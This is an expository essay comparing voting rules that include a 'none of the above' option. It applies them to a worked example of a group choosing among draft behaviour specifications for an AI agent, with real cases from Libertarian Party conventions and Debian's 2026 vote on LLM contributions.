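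In Europe, a "none of the above" option might mostly replace spoiled ballots. Researchers surveyed people in eight countries after the European Parliament elections of May 2019 and looked at who would choose the option if they could. According to *Who would vote NOTA?* (2023), offering it would reduce invalid votes more than it would reduce abstention, and much more than it would reduce votes for protest parties. This differs from the Indian result partly because Indian voters could no longer hand in a blank or spoiled paper once electronic voting machines were introduced, so abstaining was the obvious way to refuse. The European answers are also about a hypothetical ballot, and people may not vote as they say they would.

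In a vote on specifications, adding N could therefore change who takes part as well as how they vote. Some of the 34 might not have voted if the ballot had listed only P, B and C. A company that reported a comfortable majority for B from that ballot would have missed them.

### Why people choose N

Ujhelyi and colleagues define everyone who chose N as a protest voter, whatever their motive. They give two reasons to think that few people pressed the button by mistake. Confusion should fade with experience, but in the 2014 general election N's average share was higher in states that had already used it (1.28%) than in states that had not (1.09%). They also found that N did not take votes mainly from the candidates next to it on the machine.

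*The Case for Nil Votes*, by Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro, describes a laboratory experiment in which voters could choose "none of the above" but had no reason to protest. One of the two candidates was right for everybody. Informed voters received an imperfect hint about which one, while uninformed voters knew only that the chances were even. An uninformed voter does better by not voting for either candidate. The informed voters will tend to back the right candidate, so a random vote for that candidate is usually unnecessary, while a random vote for the other could make the wrong candidate win.

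The experiment had four versions. Voting was either voluntary or compulsory (with a heavy penalty for abstaining), and the ballot either included a nil vote or did not. A nil vote had no effect on who won. The table shows what the uninformed voters did in the voluntary versions.

| | Without a nil vote | With a nil vote |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 45% | about 45% |
| Voted for a candidate | 55% | 33% |
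| Chose the nil vote | – | 21% |

When voting was compulsory, 39% of the uninformed voters chose the nil vote if it was on the ballot, and 14% cast an invalid vote if it wasn't. The groups were small (that 14% was five people), and the fall from 55% to 33% in the voluntary versions was statistically significant in one test but not in another. Still, a good many people used the nil option even though they had no objection to either candidate.

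Outside the laboratory, protest seems to matter more. *The effect of a 'None of the above' ballot paper option* (Ambrus, Greiner and Zednik, 2025) describes online survey experiments run in the weeks before the 2016 US presidential election and that year's Austrian presidential run-off. Some participants saw the real ballot paper and others saw one with "none of the above" (N) added. An earlier version of the paper (2020) reports that N increased participation and reduced the vote shares of non-establishment candidates. A press release from BlueSky Education adds that N took votes from Trump in the American experiment. In the Austrian one, people used N more often, and it took votes from both candidates.

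The researchers had expected uninformed voters to be the main users of "none of the above." In the WU Vienna interview *Anita Zednik & Ben Greiner*, Greiner says the results did not support this. Protest, rather than a lack of political information, was the decisive factor in both countries.

The eight-country survey falls somewhere between these findings. In an early summary, *Ignorance, Alienation, Protest or Distrust?*, Plescia, Kritzinger and Singh rank alienation and indifference above ignorance as motives. Singh, Plescia and Kritzinger later wrote in *'None of the above'* that the people most drawn to N include those who distrust political institutions, but also those who know little about politics or have little interest in it. The published article found no link with broadly undemocratic attitudes.

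Uninformed voters may be more common in a vote on specifications than in a presidential election. Almost every American voter in 2016 had an opinion of Trump and Clinton, but far fewer people would have read three long documents about how an AI agent should behave. Participants who are paid to finish the ballot are also in much the same position as compulsory voters. Ujhelyi and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the Indians who now abstain would choose "none of the above" if they had to vote.

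### What a large vote for N shows

The total for N therefore combines voters who may have had different reasons. Some of the 34 in the example may have read all three drafts and rejected them, some may distrust the company, and others may not know which draft is best and not want to guess. We can't tell from the ballots alone how many voters had each reason. If nine of the 34 had no opinion, removing their ballots would leave N with 25 first choices, one fewer than P, and N would lose its plurality. N would still beat C head-to-head, by 51 to 40.

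The simplest remedy is a separate box for "I have no view on these specifications", which officials would count as participation but not as a vote for N. But Ambrus and colleagues estimated from their laboratory election that about 45% of people dislike doing anything except voting for a candidate, even when they know nothing about the candidates. Some uninformed voters will therefore choose P, B or C, so a win for one of them won't reflect approval alone either.

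N also misses people who object to the vote itself. *Voting against or against voting?* (2025) distinguishes voting negatively, which is associated with both dissatisfaction and belief in elections, from being disillusioned with voting altogether. Someone who thinks a company should not hold a referendum on its own product may not vote, and a low vote for N wouldn't show that this person is content.

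It is hard to say how much of this applies to votes on texts. The Indian option can't stop anyone from taking office, and the European survey and the 2016 experiments tested N on imaginary ballots. A binding N might attract people who now see no point in choosing it, and put off people who use it as a harmless complaint. So the Indian share of about 1.5% is a poor guide to how many people would reject a list of specifications if N were binding.

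Candidates also change their proposals in response to "none of the above" (N), and people drafting options for an AI's behavior might do the same. Ambrus, Greiner and Zednik tested this with a laboratory game in which an establishment candidate proposed either a selfish or a fair policy, and voters could support the candidate or an inefficient protest option. With N on the ballot, fewer people voted for the protest option. The candidates expected this and proposed the selfish policy more often, since they were in less danger of losing. A company could likewise use a non-binding N to collect critics' votes without hurting the draft it prefers. A binding N should give the company more reason to care about those votes, though the game did not test one.

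Votes for N are more useful when the options are texts rather than candidates, because drafters can revise a text. The ballot can ask everyone who ranks N first which change, if any, would make one of the specifications acceptable. If 20 of the 34 said they would accept C with a ban on spending money without permission, the next list could include that version. If most of the 34 said no change would be enough, another redraft would probably be a waste of time.

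## Counting first choices: plurality and run-offs

The simplest ways to count a vote start from first choices. In the 100-voter example, N, P or C can win under these methods, depending on details few voters would notice, but B never wins, even though it is the only specification a majority accepts. From first choice to last, 34 voters rank the options N, C, B, P, another 26 rank them P, B, N, C, another 22 rank them C, B, N, P, and the remaining 18 rank them B, C, N, P. For now, we assume everyone votes sincerely.

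| Procedure | Outcome | Deciding count |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, N binding | N | 34 first choices |
| Plurality, N non-binding | P | 26 first choices |
| Top-two run-off, open to N | N | 74 to 26 over P |
| Top-two run-off, closed to N | C | 74 to 26 over P |
| Instant run-off, N an ordinary option | N | 60 to 40 over C |
| Instant run-off without N, then a vote on the winner | The fallback | C loses to N, 40 to 60 |

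### A single count

If N is binding, it wins under plurality with 34 first choices. If N is non-binding, officials report its 34 votes but adopt P, which has 26 first choices and is ranked last by the other 74 voters.

The non-binding N is partly responsible for that. If the ballot had listed only the three drafts, and the 34 had marked the one they minded least, C would have won with 56 votes. By marking N they gave up their say over the drafts and got the one they liked least. So N can change the winner even though it is supposed to have no effect. But if the 34 had come to vote only because N was on the ballot, as most of India's N voters apparently did, it would not have changed the result. Without them P would still have led, with 26 votes to 22 and 18.

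### Two rounds of voting

In a top-two run-off, each voter marks one option, and if no option gets more than half the votes, the leading two go to a second ballot. The organisers have to decide whether N can be one of those two.

If it can, N and P go through, and N wins by 74 to 26. Of those 74 voters, 40 would accept either B or C, but in the second ballot they could only choose between P and nothing. The result therefore makes refusal look more widespread than it is.

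If N can't advance to the run-off, the finalists are P and C, and C wins, again by 74 to 26. That margin is no better a guide to what people want, because 34 of C's 74 votes come from people who reject every draft, and 60 of the 100 voters rank N above C. If three of C's supporters had voted for B instead, B would have reached the run-off and beaten P by 74 to 26.

### Instant run-off

Instant run-off uses rankings, so people vote only once. Officials count first choices, drop the option with the fewest, and pass each of its ballots to the next option on that ballot that is still in the race. They repeat this until one option has more than half. Treating N like any other option gives these counts:

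| | First count | After B goes out | After P goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 34 | 34 | 60 |
| P | 26 | 26 | – |
| C | 22 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 18 | – | – |

B goes out first, and its 18 ballots pass to C. P goes out next. Its 26 supporters ranked B second, but B is already out, so their ballots pass to N, which beats C by 60 to 40.

The organisers could keep the two questions apart by first choosing the best draft without N on the ballot, and then asking whether the group wants that draft or N. Many organisations use something like this "choose, then ratify" procedure when a committee picks a proposal and the members vote on it. In the example, C wins the first stage immediately with 56 first choices, 34 of them from the people who reject everything. C then loses to N by 40 to 60, so the fallback takes effect, although B would have beaten N by 66 to 34.

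Everyone has voted honestly. The 34 prefer C to the other drafts but prefer N to C, so they help choose C for ratification and then help vote it down. B would still lose if they were left out of the first stage. Among the other 66 voters, B still has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first, C beats P by 40 to 26, and C then fails ratification as before.

One repair is to remove C if it fails ratification and let the group choose between P and B. B wins that vote by 74 to 26 and passes ratification by 66 to 34. The rules would have to provide for this second attempt in advance, because otherwise a company that wanted the fallback could stop after the first.

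### Why B never wins

Plurality does not count B's 48 second choices. The two kinds of run-off count some lower choices, but only for options that survive the early cuts, and first choices determine which options survive. Under instant run-off, a voter's second choice counts only after their first has been eliminated. The 26 second choices that B has from P's supporters would put it well ahead of C, but B is eliminated while P is still in the race.

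The Liberals in Miller's example had the same problem. They were the Condorcet winner, whereas B loses to C, so B's claim is weaker and it would be wrong to call B the rightful winner. But B would beat either N or P in a final, and if the first count eliminates B, the group never finds out that it had an acceptable draft.

A few votes could also change the result. If three of C's supporters put B first, B has 21 votes and C has 19, so C goes out instead. C's ballots pass to B, P goes out next, and B beats N by 66 to 34. All of C's supporters prefer B to N, so the three would have had good reason to do this if they had foreseen the result.

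### Rules for N in a run-off

The organisers can treat N as an ordinary option that may be eliminated early, or they can protect it until the end. The choice makes no difference in the example, because N is never last, but it matters when people are deeply divided. Suppose the only drafts are P and C.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | P | N | C |
| 40 | C | N | P |
| 15 | N | C | P |

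If officials can drop N, they drop it first, with 15 votes, and C beats P by 55 to 45. The group adopts C even though 60 of the 100 voters prefer N. If officials can drop only drafts, they drop C, its 40 ballots pass to N, and N beats P by 55 to 45. Protecting N ensures that the group never adopts a draft that most voters rank below N, because the last draft has to beat N to win. It doesn't ensure that an acceptable draft reaches that final comparison, as B shows.

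Protecting N in a top-two run-off means reserving it a place in the final, which leaves only one place for a draft. Here that place would go to P, which has the most first choices but the worst chance of beating N. Barring N from the final lets two drafts compete but guarantees that one of them wins, so barring N makes sense only if N is non-binding or the winner must still be ratified.

The organisers also need to say whether the winner needs a majority of all the ballots or only of those that still rank an option in the race. Some voters rank only one or two options, and their ballots stop counting for anyone once those options are eliminated. Suppose the ballot lists only the three drafts, and the 34 voters who reject all of them hand in blank papers. After B is eliminated, C has 40 votes to P's 26. C wins if only the ballots that still rank a remaining draft count, because it has 61%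 of them. If the majority must be of all the ballots, the group adopts nothing, because C has only 40%.

Requiring a majority of all ballots makes a blank ballot count as a vote against every draft. That seems fair for the 34, who do oppose every draft, but it is less fair to someone who left it blank because they had no opinion. If N is on the ballot, voters can use it to reject every draft, and officials can leave blank ballots out of the total without ignoring anyone's refusal.

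### The 2024 Libertarian convention

The US Libertarian Party, which uses N in this way, has tested several of these rules. It picks its presidential candidate by repeated ballots at a national convention. Each delegate votes for one option, the party eliminates the weakest candidates, and the delegates vote again. Political scientists call this an exhaustive ballot. It resembles instant run-off, except that voters see the result of each round before the next.

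The Libertarian Party's *2024 Indexed LP Bylaws and Convention Rules w 2022 JC Rules* (2024) requires a candidate to win a majority. If nobody does, the party strikes the candidate with the fewest votes and any others below 5%. Votes for "none of the above" count towards the total, and if it gets a majority, the party nominates nobody. Delegates in 2024 used the 2022 edition, according to the party's *Delegate Manual 2024* (2024), but the balloting followed the same pattern.

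*LP National Convention Day Three* (Third Party Watch, 2024) records a short nominating speech for N. The full results come from Independent Political Report (2024).

| Round | Chase Oliver | Michael Rectenwald | Mike ter Maat | N | Out after this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 259 | 141 | 11 | Ballay (21), Kennedy (19), Anderson (16), Olivier (4) |
| 2 | 219 | 293 | 162 | 7 | Hornberger (37) |
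| 3 | 230 | 319 | 165 | 9 | Smith (45) |
| 4 | 231 | 335 | 175 | 10 | Mapstead (139) |
| 5 | 286 | 334 | 225 | 22 | ter Maat |
| 6 | 423 | 382 | – | 44 | Rectenwald |
| 7 | 497 | – | – | 300 | – |

N got 11 votes in the first round, but three of the four candidates the party eliminated, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr., got more. N would have been eliminated too if the 5% rule had applied to it.

Rectenwald led for five rounds. Reason's *Chase Oliver Is the Libertarian Party's Presidential Pick* (2024) explains that he was the favourite of the Mises Caucus, the right-leaning faction that had controlled the party since 2022. When ter Maat went out, he endorsed Oliver in return for Oliver's support as the vice-presidential candidate. Oliver then led Rectenwald by 423 votes to 382, but N had 44 votes and other names had 5, which left Oliver five short of the 428 he needed for a majority.

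The party counted votes for N in the total, which left Oliver with 49.53%, short of a majority. Without them, he would have had 52% and the nomination. After some deliberation, the party eliminated Rectenwald and held a seventh round between Oliver and N, according to Ballotpedia's *Libertarian Party presidential nomination, 2024*. The party's chair, Angela McArdle, told the delegates that there would be no candidate if N won. Oliver won by 497 votes to 300, with 23 for other names.

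N gained 256 votes between the last two rounds. If these all came from Rectenwald's supporters, about two thirds of his supporters preferred no candidate to Oliver. A final between Oliver and Rectenwald alone would have shown that Oliver was the more popular of the two, but not that more than a third of the delegates would rather leave the presidential race than run him.

Ter Maat may also have been the convention's version of B. He was third when he was eliminated, and both sides had offered him the vice-presidential place, so he was presumably tolerable to both. He might have beaten Oliver or Rectenwald head-to-head, but we can't know from the totals because delegates marked only one name in each round.

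### When N beat the last candidate

N did win a round in the party's 2012 election for national chair. The two declared candidates were Mark Hinkle, the chair at the time, and Mark Rutherford. Hinkle was eliminated after the first round, and N beat Rutherford 273 to 269 in the next. Reason's *Anarchy at the Libertarian Party Convention* describes the boos and accusations of vote tampering that followed. A revote put Rutherford narrowly ahead, but the delegates threw out that result too.

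They voted again, and Rutherford led N by 278 to 277. Then, according to the blog post *bad day at red rock*, the official in charge accepted one write-in vote. This brought the total to 556, so Rutherford had exactly half the votes rather than a majority, and the convention had no winner.

The next day the delegates reopened nominations. Geoff Neale, who had not run the day before (Ballot Access News), led Rutherford by 212 to 205, with 29 votes for N. Again neither candidate had a majority. Rutherford was eliminated, and Neale beat N by 264 to 159 (Libertarian Party, 2012).

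In the chair's election, N had the effect its supporters hope for, since it led to a new candidate whom most delegates accepted. The election also shows that rules that seem trivial can matter a great deal when the vote is close. A group voting on specifications should decide before the count when to allow a recount and whether to include write-in votes in the total. When N wins a party office, the Libertarian rules now bar the losing candidates from filling the vacancy in that term. A similar rule could keep rejected specifications off the next list.

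### Winning outright with less than half

Some run-off elections let a candidate win in the first round with less than half the vote, such as 40% in Costa Rica. Organisers of a vote on specifications might like this because it often avoids a second ballot. But *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections* (Bouton, 2012) shows that a threshold below half can let the Condorcet loser win. This is the option that would lose to every other head-to-head, which is P in the 100-voter example.

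Bouton's main model has three candidates, A, B and C. A minority supports C. Everyone else puts C last, but they disagree about whether A or B is best. Suppose C has 41% support, A has 30% and B has 29%, and the threshold is 40%. If everybody votes for their favourite, C wins at once, although 59% of voters put C last.

Bouton shows why the 59% might not gather behind A or B, even if they can all see that C is about to win. A voter who cares only about the result should consider when one vote would change it. With these numbers, the most likely cases are that C is right at the 40% threshold, or that A and B are almost level for second place. If C is at 40%, a vote for either A or B raises the total and so helps to push C below the threshold. C would then almost certainly lose the second round. B's supporters can therefore oppose C by voting for B, and have no reason to switch to A. A's supporters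 can reason the same way, so the votes stay divided and C wins.

Bouton calls this the Ortega effect, after Nicaragua's 2006 presidential election. A candidate there could win outright with 40%, or with 35% and a five-point lead. Right-wing voters were in the majority but had two candidates, who got 28.3% and 27.1%. Daniel Ortega won with 38%. Polls had indicated this result, but right-wing voters still did not unite behind one candidate.

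The theorem applies when A and B have nearly equal support and C's support is just above the threshold. The size of the electorate is random, and voters know roughly how many people hold each view but not exactly who will turn up. The result is an equilibrium, meaning that no voter could do better by changing only their own vote. There are other equilibria in which the 59% all vote for A, or all for B, and C loses. The effect is worrying because the bad equilibrium is stable, meaning that small changes in how people vote do not break it up. Bouton notes that under ordinary plurality, an equilibrium in which C is the only likely winner is generally unstable. A low threshold can therefore be worse than having no second round.

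Voters in Bouton's model can choose a candidate or abstain, but they can't vote for N. His reasoning seems to carry over if N counts towards the total, because a vote for N also makes it harder for the leading draft to reach 40%. People who dislike that draft could then divide their votes among three options instead of two. This is an inference that Bouton doesn't prove. *Miscounts, Duverger's Law and Duverger's Hypothesis* (Messner and Polborn, 2011) describes the closest model with a fallback, which is Myatt's from 2007. In that model, the status quo stays unless one of two alternatives gets enough votes, so the people who want change have to decide which alternative to unite behind. Supporters of B and C who dislike the fallback would face much the same problem.

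Setting the threshold at half removes the Ortega effect, but Bouton finds that voters may unite behind one acceptable candidate in the first round and abandon another whom most people prefer. They do this for fear that C will win the second round if different people vote in it. With a threshold of half or more, this fear disappears if exactly the same people vote in both rounds. A company can come close to that by consulting a fixed panel, but not by holding an open vote on a website.

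### Dropping one option at a time

B goes out early because voters look only at their favourites, and they might keep it in if they looked ahead. In *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2007) study voters who do look ahead, in a group that drops exactly one option after each ballot. In the simplest version, which they call "weakest link" voting, each person votes for one option, the option with the fewest votes goes out, and everyone votes again until one is left.

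One of their examples has three voters and four candidates, w, x, y and z. The first voter ranks them y, x, z, w, the second ranks them z, x, y, w, and the third ranks them w, x, z, y. Candidate x beats each of the others head to head by two votes to one but is nobody's first choice, so x is eliminated in the first round if everyone votes sincerely.

Now suppose the voters reason backwards from the final round. If x is eliminated, z will win, since z beats both y and w. The first and third voters prefer x to z, so they vote for x in the first round and x survives. For the same reason, x survives every later round.

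The general theorem is that the Condorcet winner wins whenever there is one. Otherwise, the winner comes from the "top cycle", the set of options that can each beat every other option either directly or through a chain of majority wins. This requires that all voters know each other's rankings, rank no two options equally, and never vote in a way that could only hurt them. Their votes in a round may depend on which options are left but not on how the earlier rounds went. Weakest-link voting always has an equilibrium that meets these conditions if there are enough voters, and seven are enough for four options.

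This model does not treat N as a special option. If officials can drop N like any other option, it is one more candidate and the theorem applies. The top cycle in the 100-voter example is B, C and N, so the theorem rules out a win for P. Which of the other three wins depends on which option officials drop first.

| First to go out | Eventual winner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| B | N | N beats both C and P |
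| C | B | B beats both N and P |
| N | C | C beats both B and P |

If P goes out first, the three that remain form a cycle, and the theorem does not say which of them wins.

The theorem is more useful if a win for N means no agent at all. The 26 supporters of P then rank C above N, which makes C the Condorcet winner, and C should win under weakest-link voting. A top-two run-off would still put N against P if people voted sincerely, and N would win by 74 to 26. The group would end up with no agent even though 66 of its 100 members prefer both B and C to having none.

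Bag and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails for top-two run-offs, for instant run-off, and for exhaustive ballots that stop as soon as one option has a majority. When several options are dropped at once, voters can't tell what will follow if the Condorcet winner is eliminated, because that depends on which other options are eliminated with it. Some voters may then have a reason to abandon the Condorcet winner. The Libertarian procedure fails the conditions in two ways, since it stops at a majority and eliminates everyone below 5% together.

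Top-two run-offs do better in Messner and Polborn's model, which has three candidates and a small chance that officials fail to count any given ballot. This uncertainty eliminates many of the bad equilibria. If majority preferences contain no cycle and only one equilibrium outcome remains, that outcome is the Condorcet winner. The case against the top-two run-off therefore depends partly on how voters deal with uncertainty, which theory alone doesn't settle.

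The assumption that voters know each other's rankings is the hardest to meet. Three people choosing a restaurant might know them, and so might a panel that has spent a weekend discussing the drafts. Thousands of users voting online could not, although a published poll before the first ballot would help. Repeated voting also takes time. The Libertarians took more than seven hours over their seven rounds, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Libertarians skip over Trump, RFK Jr. for Chase Oliver* (2024), and the number of votes fell from 915 in the first round to 820 in the last. Four options would need only three ballots, but voters who drop out could easily change the result, since B and C are only four first choices apart in the example.

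## Counting rankings and approvals against none of the above

Unlike plurality and the run-offs, several rules that use more of each ballot pick B in the 100-voter example. Some of these rules first test each specification against N, while others count N as one more candidate. With some other sets of ballots, this difference changes the winner.

### Screen, then choose

One rule is to drop every specification that fails to beat N and then pick among those left. In the example, P (26 votes against N) and C (40) drop out, leaving only B (66), which wins.

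If officials choose a winning draft first and then test it against N, the group adopts nothing from the same ballots, because B is already out when C loses to N. Screening every draft against N first prevents a draft that the group would refuse from eliminating one that it would accept.

Switzerland screens proposals before comparing them when its government answers a popular initiative with a counter-proposal. Voters say yes or no to each proposal, and then say which of the two they prefer. A proposal needs more yes votes than no votes to pass, and the preference matters only if both pass. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2014) describes this procedure, which the Swiss adopted for national votes in 1987.

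When three or more proposals can pass, the organisers need a fuller rule for choosing between them. The cantons of Bern and Nidwalden pick the proposal that beats the most other approved proposals head-to-head. If proposals tie, Bern adds up each proposal's votes across all the comparisons, while Nidwalden subtracts each proposal's no votes from its yes votes.

Screening doesn't favour B in particular. If a win for N means no agent, C also passes screening and then beats B by 56 to 44.

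### N as an ordinary candidate

Officials could instead treat N like any other name on the ballot. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, recommended this in 1873 for any election in which "no election" was a permitted result. In the example, B, N and C form a cycle, so a rule that compares the options in pairs must go against one of those three majorities.

Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. B's worst defeat is against C, which 56 voters rank above B. The corresponding numbers are 60 for C, 66 for N and 74 for P, so B wins.

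The Schulze method also counts indirect wins. Markus Schulze proposed it in 1997, and *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) sets out the theory. A path from one option to another is a chain of majority wins, and its strength is the smallest number of winning votes in the chain. For example, B beats N with 66 votes and N beats C with 60, so the path from B to C through N has strength 60. Officials find the strongest path in each direction between every two options, and the option with the stronger path to the other ranks higher. The table shows the strength of the strongest path from each row's option to each column's option.

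| | B | C | N | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 60 | 66 | 74 |
| C | 56 | – | 56 | 74 |
| N | 56 | 60 | – | 74 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

C beats B directly with 56 votes, but B's indirect path to C has strength 60, so B ranks above C. B also ranks above N, by 66 to 56, and above P, which has no path to any other option, so B wins. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) contains a similar case, in which an option loses a direct contest of strength 4 but ranks above its opponent because of an indirect path of strength 10.

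Minimax and the Schulze method usually pick the same winner. Schulze cites random simulations by Wright in which they did so almost 99% of the time. But they can give different results for N. Suppose 100 voters rank N and three drafts, F, G and H, and 51 voters put N last while 49 put it first.

| Order of the drafts | Voters who put N last | Voters who put N first |
|---|---|---|
| F, G, H | 18 | 17 |
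| G, H, F | 17 | 16 |
| H, F, G | 16 | 16 |

Every draft beats "none of the above" (N) by 51 to 49. The drafts form a cycle, in which F beats G by 67 to 33, G beats H by 68 to 32 and H beats F by 65 to 35. Minimax picks N, even though it loses to every draft, because its worst defeat is narrower than any draft's worst defeat. The Schulze method picks F. N can't win under Schulze because it beats nothing and so has no path to any draft. A company that wanted N to win could make that more likely under minimax by listing drafts that divide opinion.

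### Points and approvals

The Borda count gives each option points for its position on each ballot. With four options, first place is worth 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. B is first for 18 voters, second for 48 and third for 34, so it gets 54 + 96 + 34 = 184 points. C gets 170, N gets 168 and P gets 78, so B wins again.

With approval ballots, the specification with the most ticks wins if more than half the voters ticked it. Otherwise, N wins. B has 66 ticks, C has 40 and P has 26.

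Condorcet, whose name we now associate with pairwise comparisons, proposed something close to this in 1788. According to Camps and colleagues, he wanted to elect the candidate with the most approvals, provided a majority approved, and to ask voters for longer lists if no candidate had a majority. He later proposed using the order of the names too. Officials would count first choices, add second choices if nobody had a majority, and then add third choices. Grand Junction, Colorado, adopted a similar count in the early twentieth century.

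Suppose officials count only the choices each voter ranks above N. In the example, no specification has a majority of first choices, but adding second choices brings B to 66, C to 40 and P to 26, so B wins at this second step. The 34 voters who put N first add nothing to these totals.

If a ballot includes a neutral mark, organisers must decide how much support a draft needs to pass. *Combining the Borda Count with Approval and Disapproval Voting* cites an objection by Balinski and Laraki that "approve" is not the opposite of "disapprove", and that voters need at least three grades. Suppose 40 voters are for a draft, 30 are against and 30 are neutral. The draft passes if it needs more support than opposition, as in Switzerland, but fails if it needs the support of more than half the voters. Requiring more than half gives a neutral mark the same effect as a vote against, so organisers who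 don't want that should use the Swiss test.

### Ballots on which the rules disagree

All these rules pick B in the example, but they can give different results. Camps and colleagues describe a case with 100 voters and two proposals, here called X and Y.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | X | N | Y |
| 35 | Y | X | N |
| 40 | N | Y | X |

X beats none of the above (N) by 60 to 40, N beats Y by 65 to 35, and Y beats X by 75 to 25. Screening and an approval count with a majority floor both drop Y and adopt X. Minimax and the Schulze method both pick N. The Borda count picks Y, with 110 points to 105 for N and 85 for X.

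Each result overrules a majority. Adopting Y is the hardest to defend if N is binding, because 65 voters refused Y. The choice between X and N is closer. X is the only draft that most voters accept, but three quarters of them prefer Y to X. The majority that accepts X is the smallest of the three, which is why minimax and the Schulze method overrule it. Camps and colleagues propose a rule that adjusts the approval scores using Schulze's paths, and it leaves the status quo in place here too.

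X seems the better answer for a group that wants N to be a test of consent. N wins only because the 40 voters who reject both drafts also said which one they minded less. If they had ranked the drafts equally, Y would have beaten X by only 35 to 25, and minimax and the Schulze method would both have adopted X. It is strange that the lower rankings of voters who reject both drafts decide whether the group adopts either one. The canton of Bern had a cycle of this kind in a referendum in November 2004.

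Counting N as an ordinary candidate can also lead to the opposite problem, where the group adopts a draft that most voters refuse. Voss's *Quorum in the Debian Voting System* describes a vote with 39 ballots. Fifteen voters rank the options X, Y, N, thirteen rank them N, X, Y, and eleven rank them Y, N, X. X beats Y by 28 to 11, Y beats N by 26 to 13, and N beats X by 24 to 15. The Schulze method disregards the smallest majority, the 24 voters who rank N above X, and so adopts X. Screening drops X and adopts Y, although 28 voters prefer X to Y.

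Voss thinks it is better to overrule 24 voters than 28, which makes sense if N is just another option. But if the organisers have promised that the group can refuse any draft, the 24 have used that right against X, and a preference between X and Y doesn't cancel their refusal. The promise would mean little if a draft could lose to N and still win.

Approval and pairwise counts can also produce different winners when both drafts pass the screen. Suppose 51 voters rank the options X, Y, N and 49 rank them Y, N, X. X is the Condorcet winner because it beats both Y and N by 51 to 49. But all 100 voters accept Y, while 49 refuse X. Y wins an approval count, and it wins the Borda count by 149 points to 102. X wins under screening followed by a pairwise vote, and also under minimax and the Schulze method.

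Condorcet's later writings favour Y. In 1789 he wrote that it is generally more important to be sure of electing someone worthy than to have a small chance of electing the worthiest. This reasoning suits a specification for an agent that affects nearly everyone, since most people can live with their second choice more easily than with something they refused. However, drafts can tie on approvals. In the 100-voter example, when a win for N means no agent, B and C get 66 approvals each, and only the rankings show that C is ahead.

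### Debian's rules

Debian, whose volunteers produce a free operating system, has included a default option in its votes since 1998. The present rules are in version 1.9 of its constitution (Debian, 2022), and Debian's list of past votes shows no later amendment. The default option for project-wide votes is now "None of the above", which avoids some of the old arguments about what "further discussion" meant.

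Developers rank as many options as they like and may rank some of them equally. Any options they leave out count as tied below the ones they ranked. The project secretary then applies two tests to each option except N.

The first is a quorum, the minimum number of voters who must rank an option above N. The constitution sets it at 3Q, where Q is half the square root of the number of developers, so with n developers the quorum is 1.5 × √n.

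The option must also beat N by a required ratio. If V(A, N) is the number of voters who rank option A above N, and V(N, A) is the number who rank N above A, then A passes when

V(A, N) ≥ S × V(N, A) and V(A, N) > V(N, A).

S is 1 for most decisions. It is 2 for overruling Debian's technical committee, and 3 for changing the constitution or a founding document such as the Social Contract, which states the project's commitments to its users. In the 100-voter example, B's ratio is 66 / 34, or about 1.94, so B would pass if S were 1 but narrowly fail if S were 2.

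The secretary drops every option that fails either test and applies the Schulze method to the rest. The constitution gives an equivalent description of the method, in which the secretary first finds the Schwartz set. An option belongs to this set if, whenever a chain of majority wins leads from another option to it, a chain also leads back. The secretary then removes the weakest majority win between options in the set, and repeats both steps until no wins remain between them. If more than one option is left, the project leader chooses.

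Debian's procedure is a form of "screen, then choose". Every option that survives its tests has beaten N directly, so N can win only if nothing survives. Camps and colleagues instead introduce Debian as a case of ranking the default together with everything else. On the ballots for which they say the Schulze method picks the default, Debian would drop Y and adopt X.

Debian also repeats its leadership election whenever N wins, so N is binding in every round, unlike in Colombia or Maharashtra.

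### Debian's vote on AI-written contributions

In 2026, Debian used these rules to vote on whether developers may contribute work written with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In April 2025, a developer had proposed that AI models released without their training data should not count as free software, but withdrew the proposal before a vote, according to the page for Debian's *General Resolution* (2025).

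Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight proposals and N. Developers voted from 15 to 28 August, and Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) reports 425 votes. With 1,045 developers, the quorum was 48.49, which every proposal passed easily. This table compares the proposals with N.

| Proposal | Above N | Below N | Ratio | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban LLM contributions in the Social Contract | 144 | 257 | 0.56 | 3 | Dropped |
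| 2. Allow them with conditions | 267 | 139 | 1.92 | 1 | Passed |
| 3. Reject LLMs as far as practical | 176 | 230 | 0.77 | 1 | Dropped |
| 4. Accept them for Debian-specific work | 259 | 146 | 1.77 | 1 | Passed |
| 5. Responsible use | 281 | 126 | 2.23 | 1 | Passed |
| 6. A cautious approach | 276 | 133 | 2.08 | 1 | Passed |
| 7. Debian is created by humans | 213 | 192 | 1.11 | 1 | Passed |
| 8. Avoid LLMs because of the climate | 225 | 176 | 1.28 | 1 | Passed |

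The next table compares the six survivors. Each number shows how many developers ranked the row's proposal above the column's.

| | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 181 | 148 | 178 | 238 | 229 |
| 4 | 136 | – | 115 | 164 | 238 | 228 |
| 5 | 203 | 232 | – | 210 | 251 | 244 |
| 6 | 173 | 189 | 130 | – | 236 | 225 |
| 7 | 149 | 150 | 139 | 133 | – | 148 |
| 8 | 162 | 164 | 154 | 155 | 179 | – |

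Proposal 5 beats all the others, so no majority has to be removed for it to win. It neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Developers remain responsible for whatever they submit and are encouraged, but not required, to disclose their use of AI. Minimax, Borda and approval would also have picked Proposal 5.

Some proposals that passed the screen contradict each other. Proposal 7 would have prohibited developers from contributing AI output directly, yet it also beat N. Since 281 voters ranked proposal 5 above N and 213 ranked proposal 7 above N, at least 69 of the 425 must have ranked both above N. Beating N shows only that a majority prefers a proposal to making no decision. If the ballot had listed only proposal 7 and N, and the developers had ranked those two in the same order as they did here, Debian would have adopted the ban.

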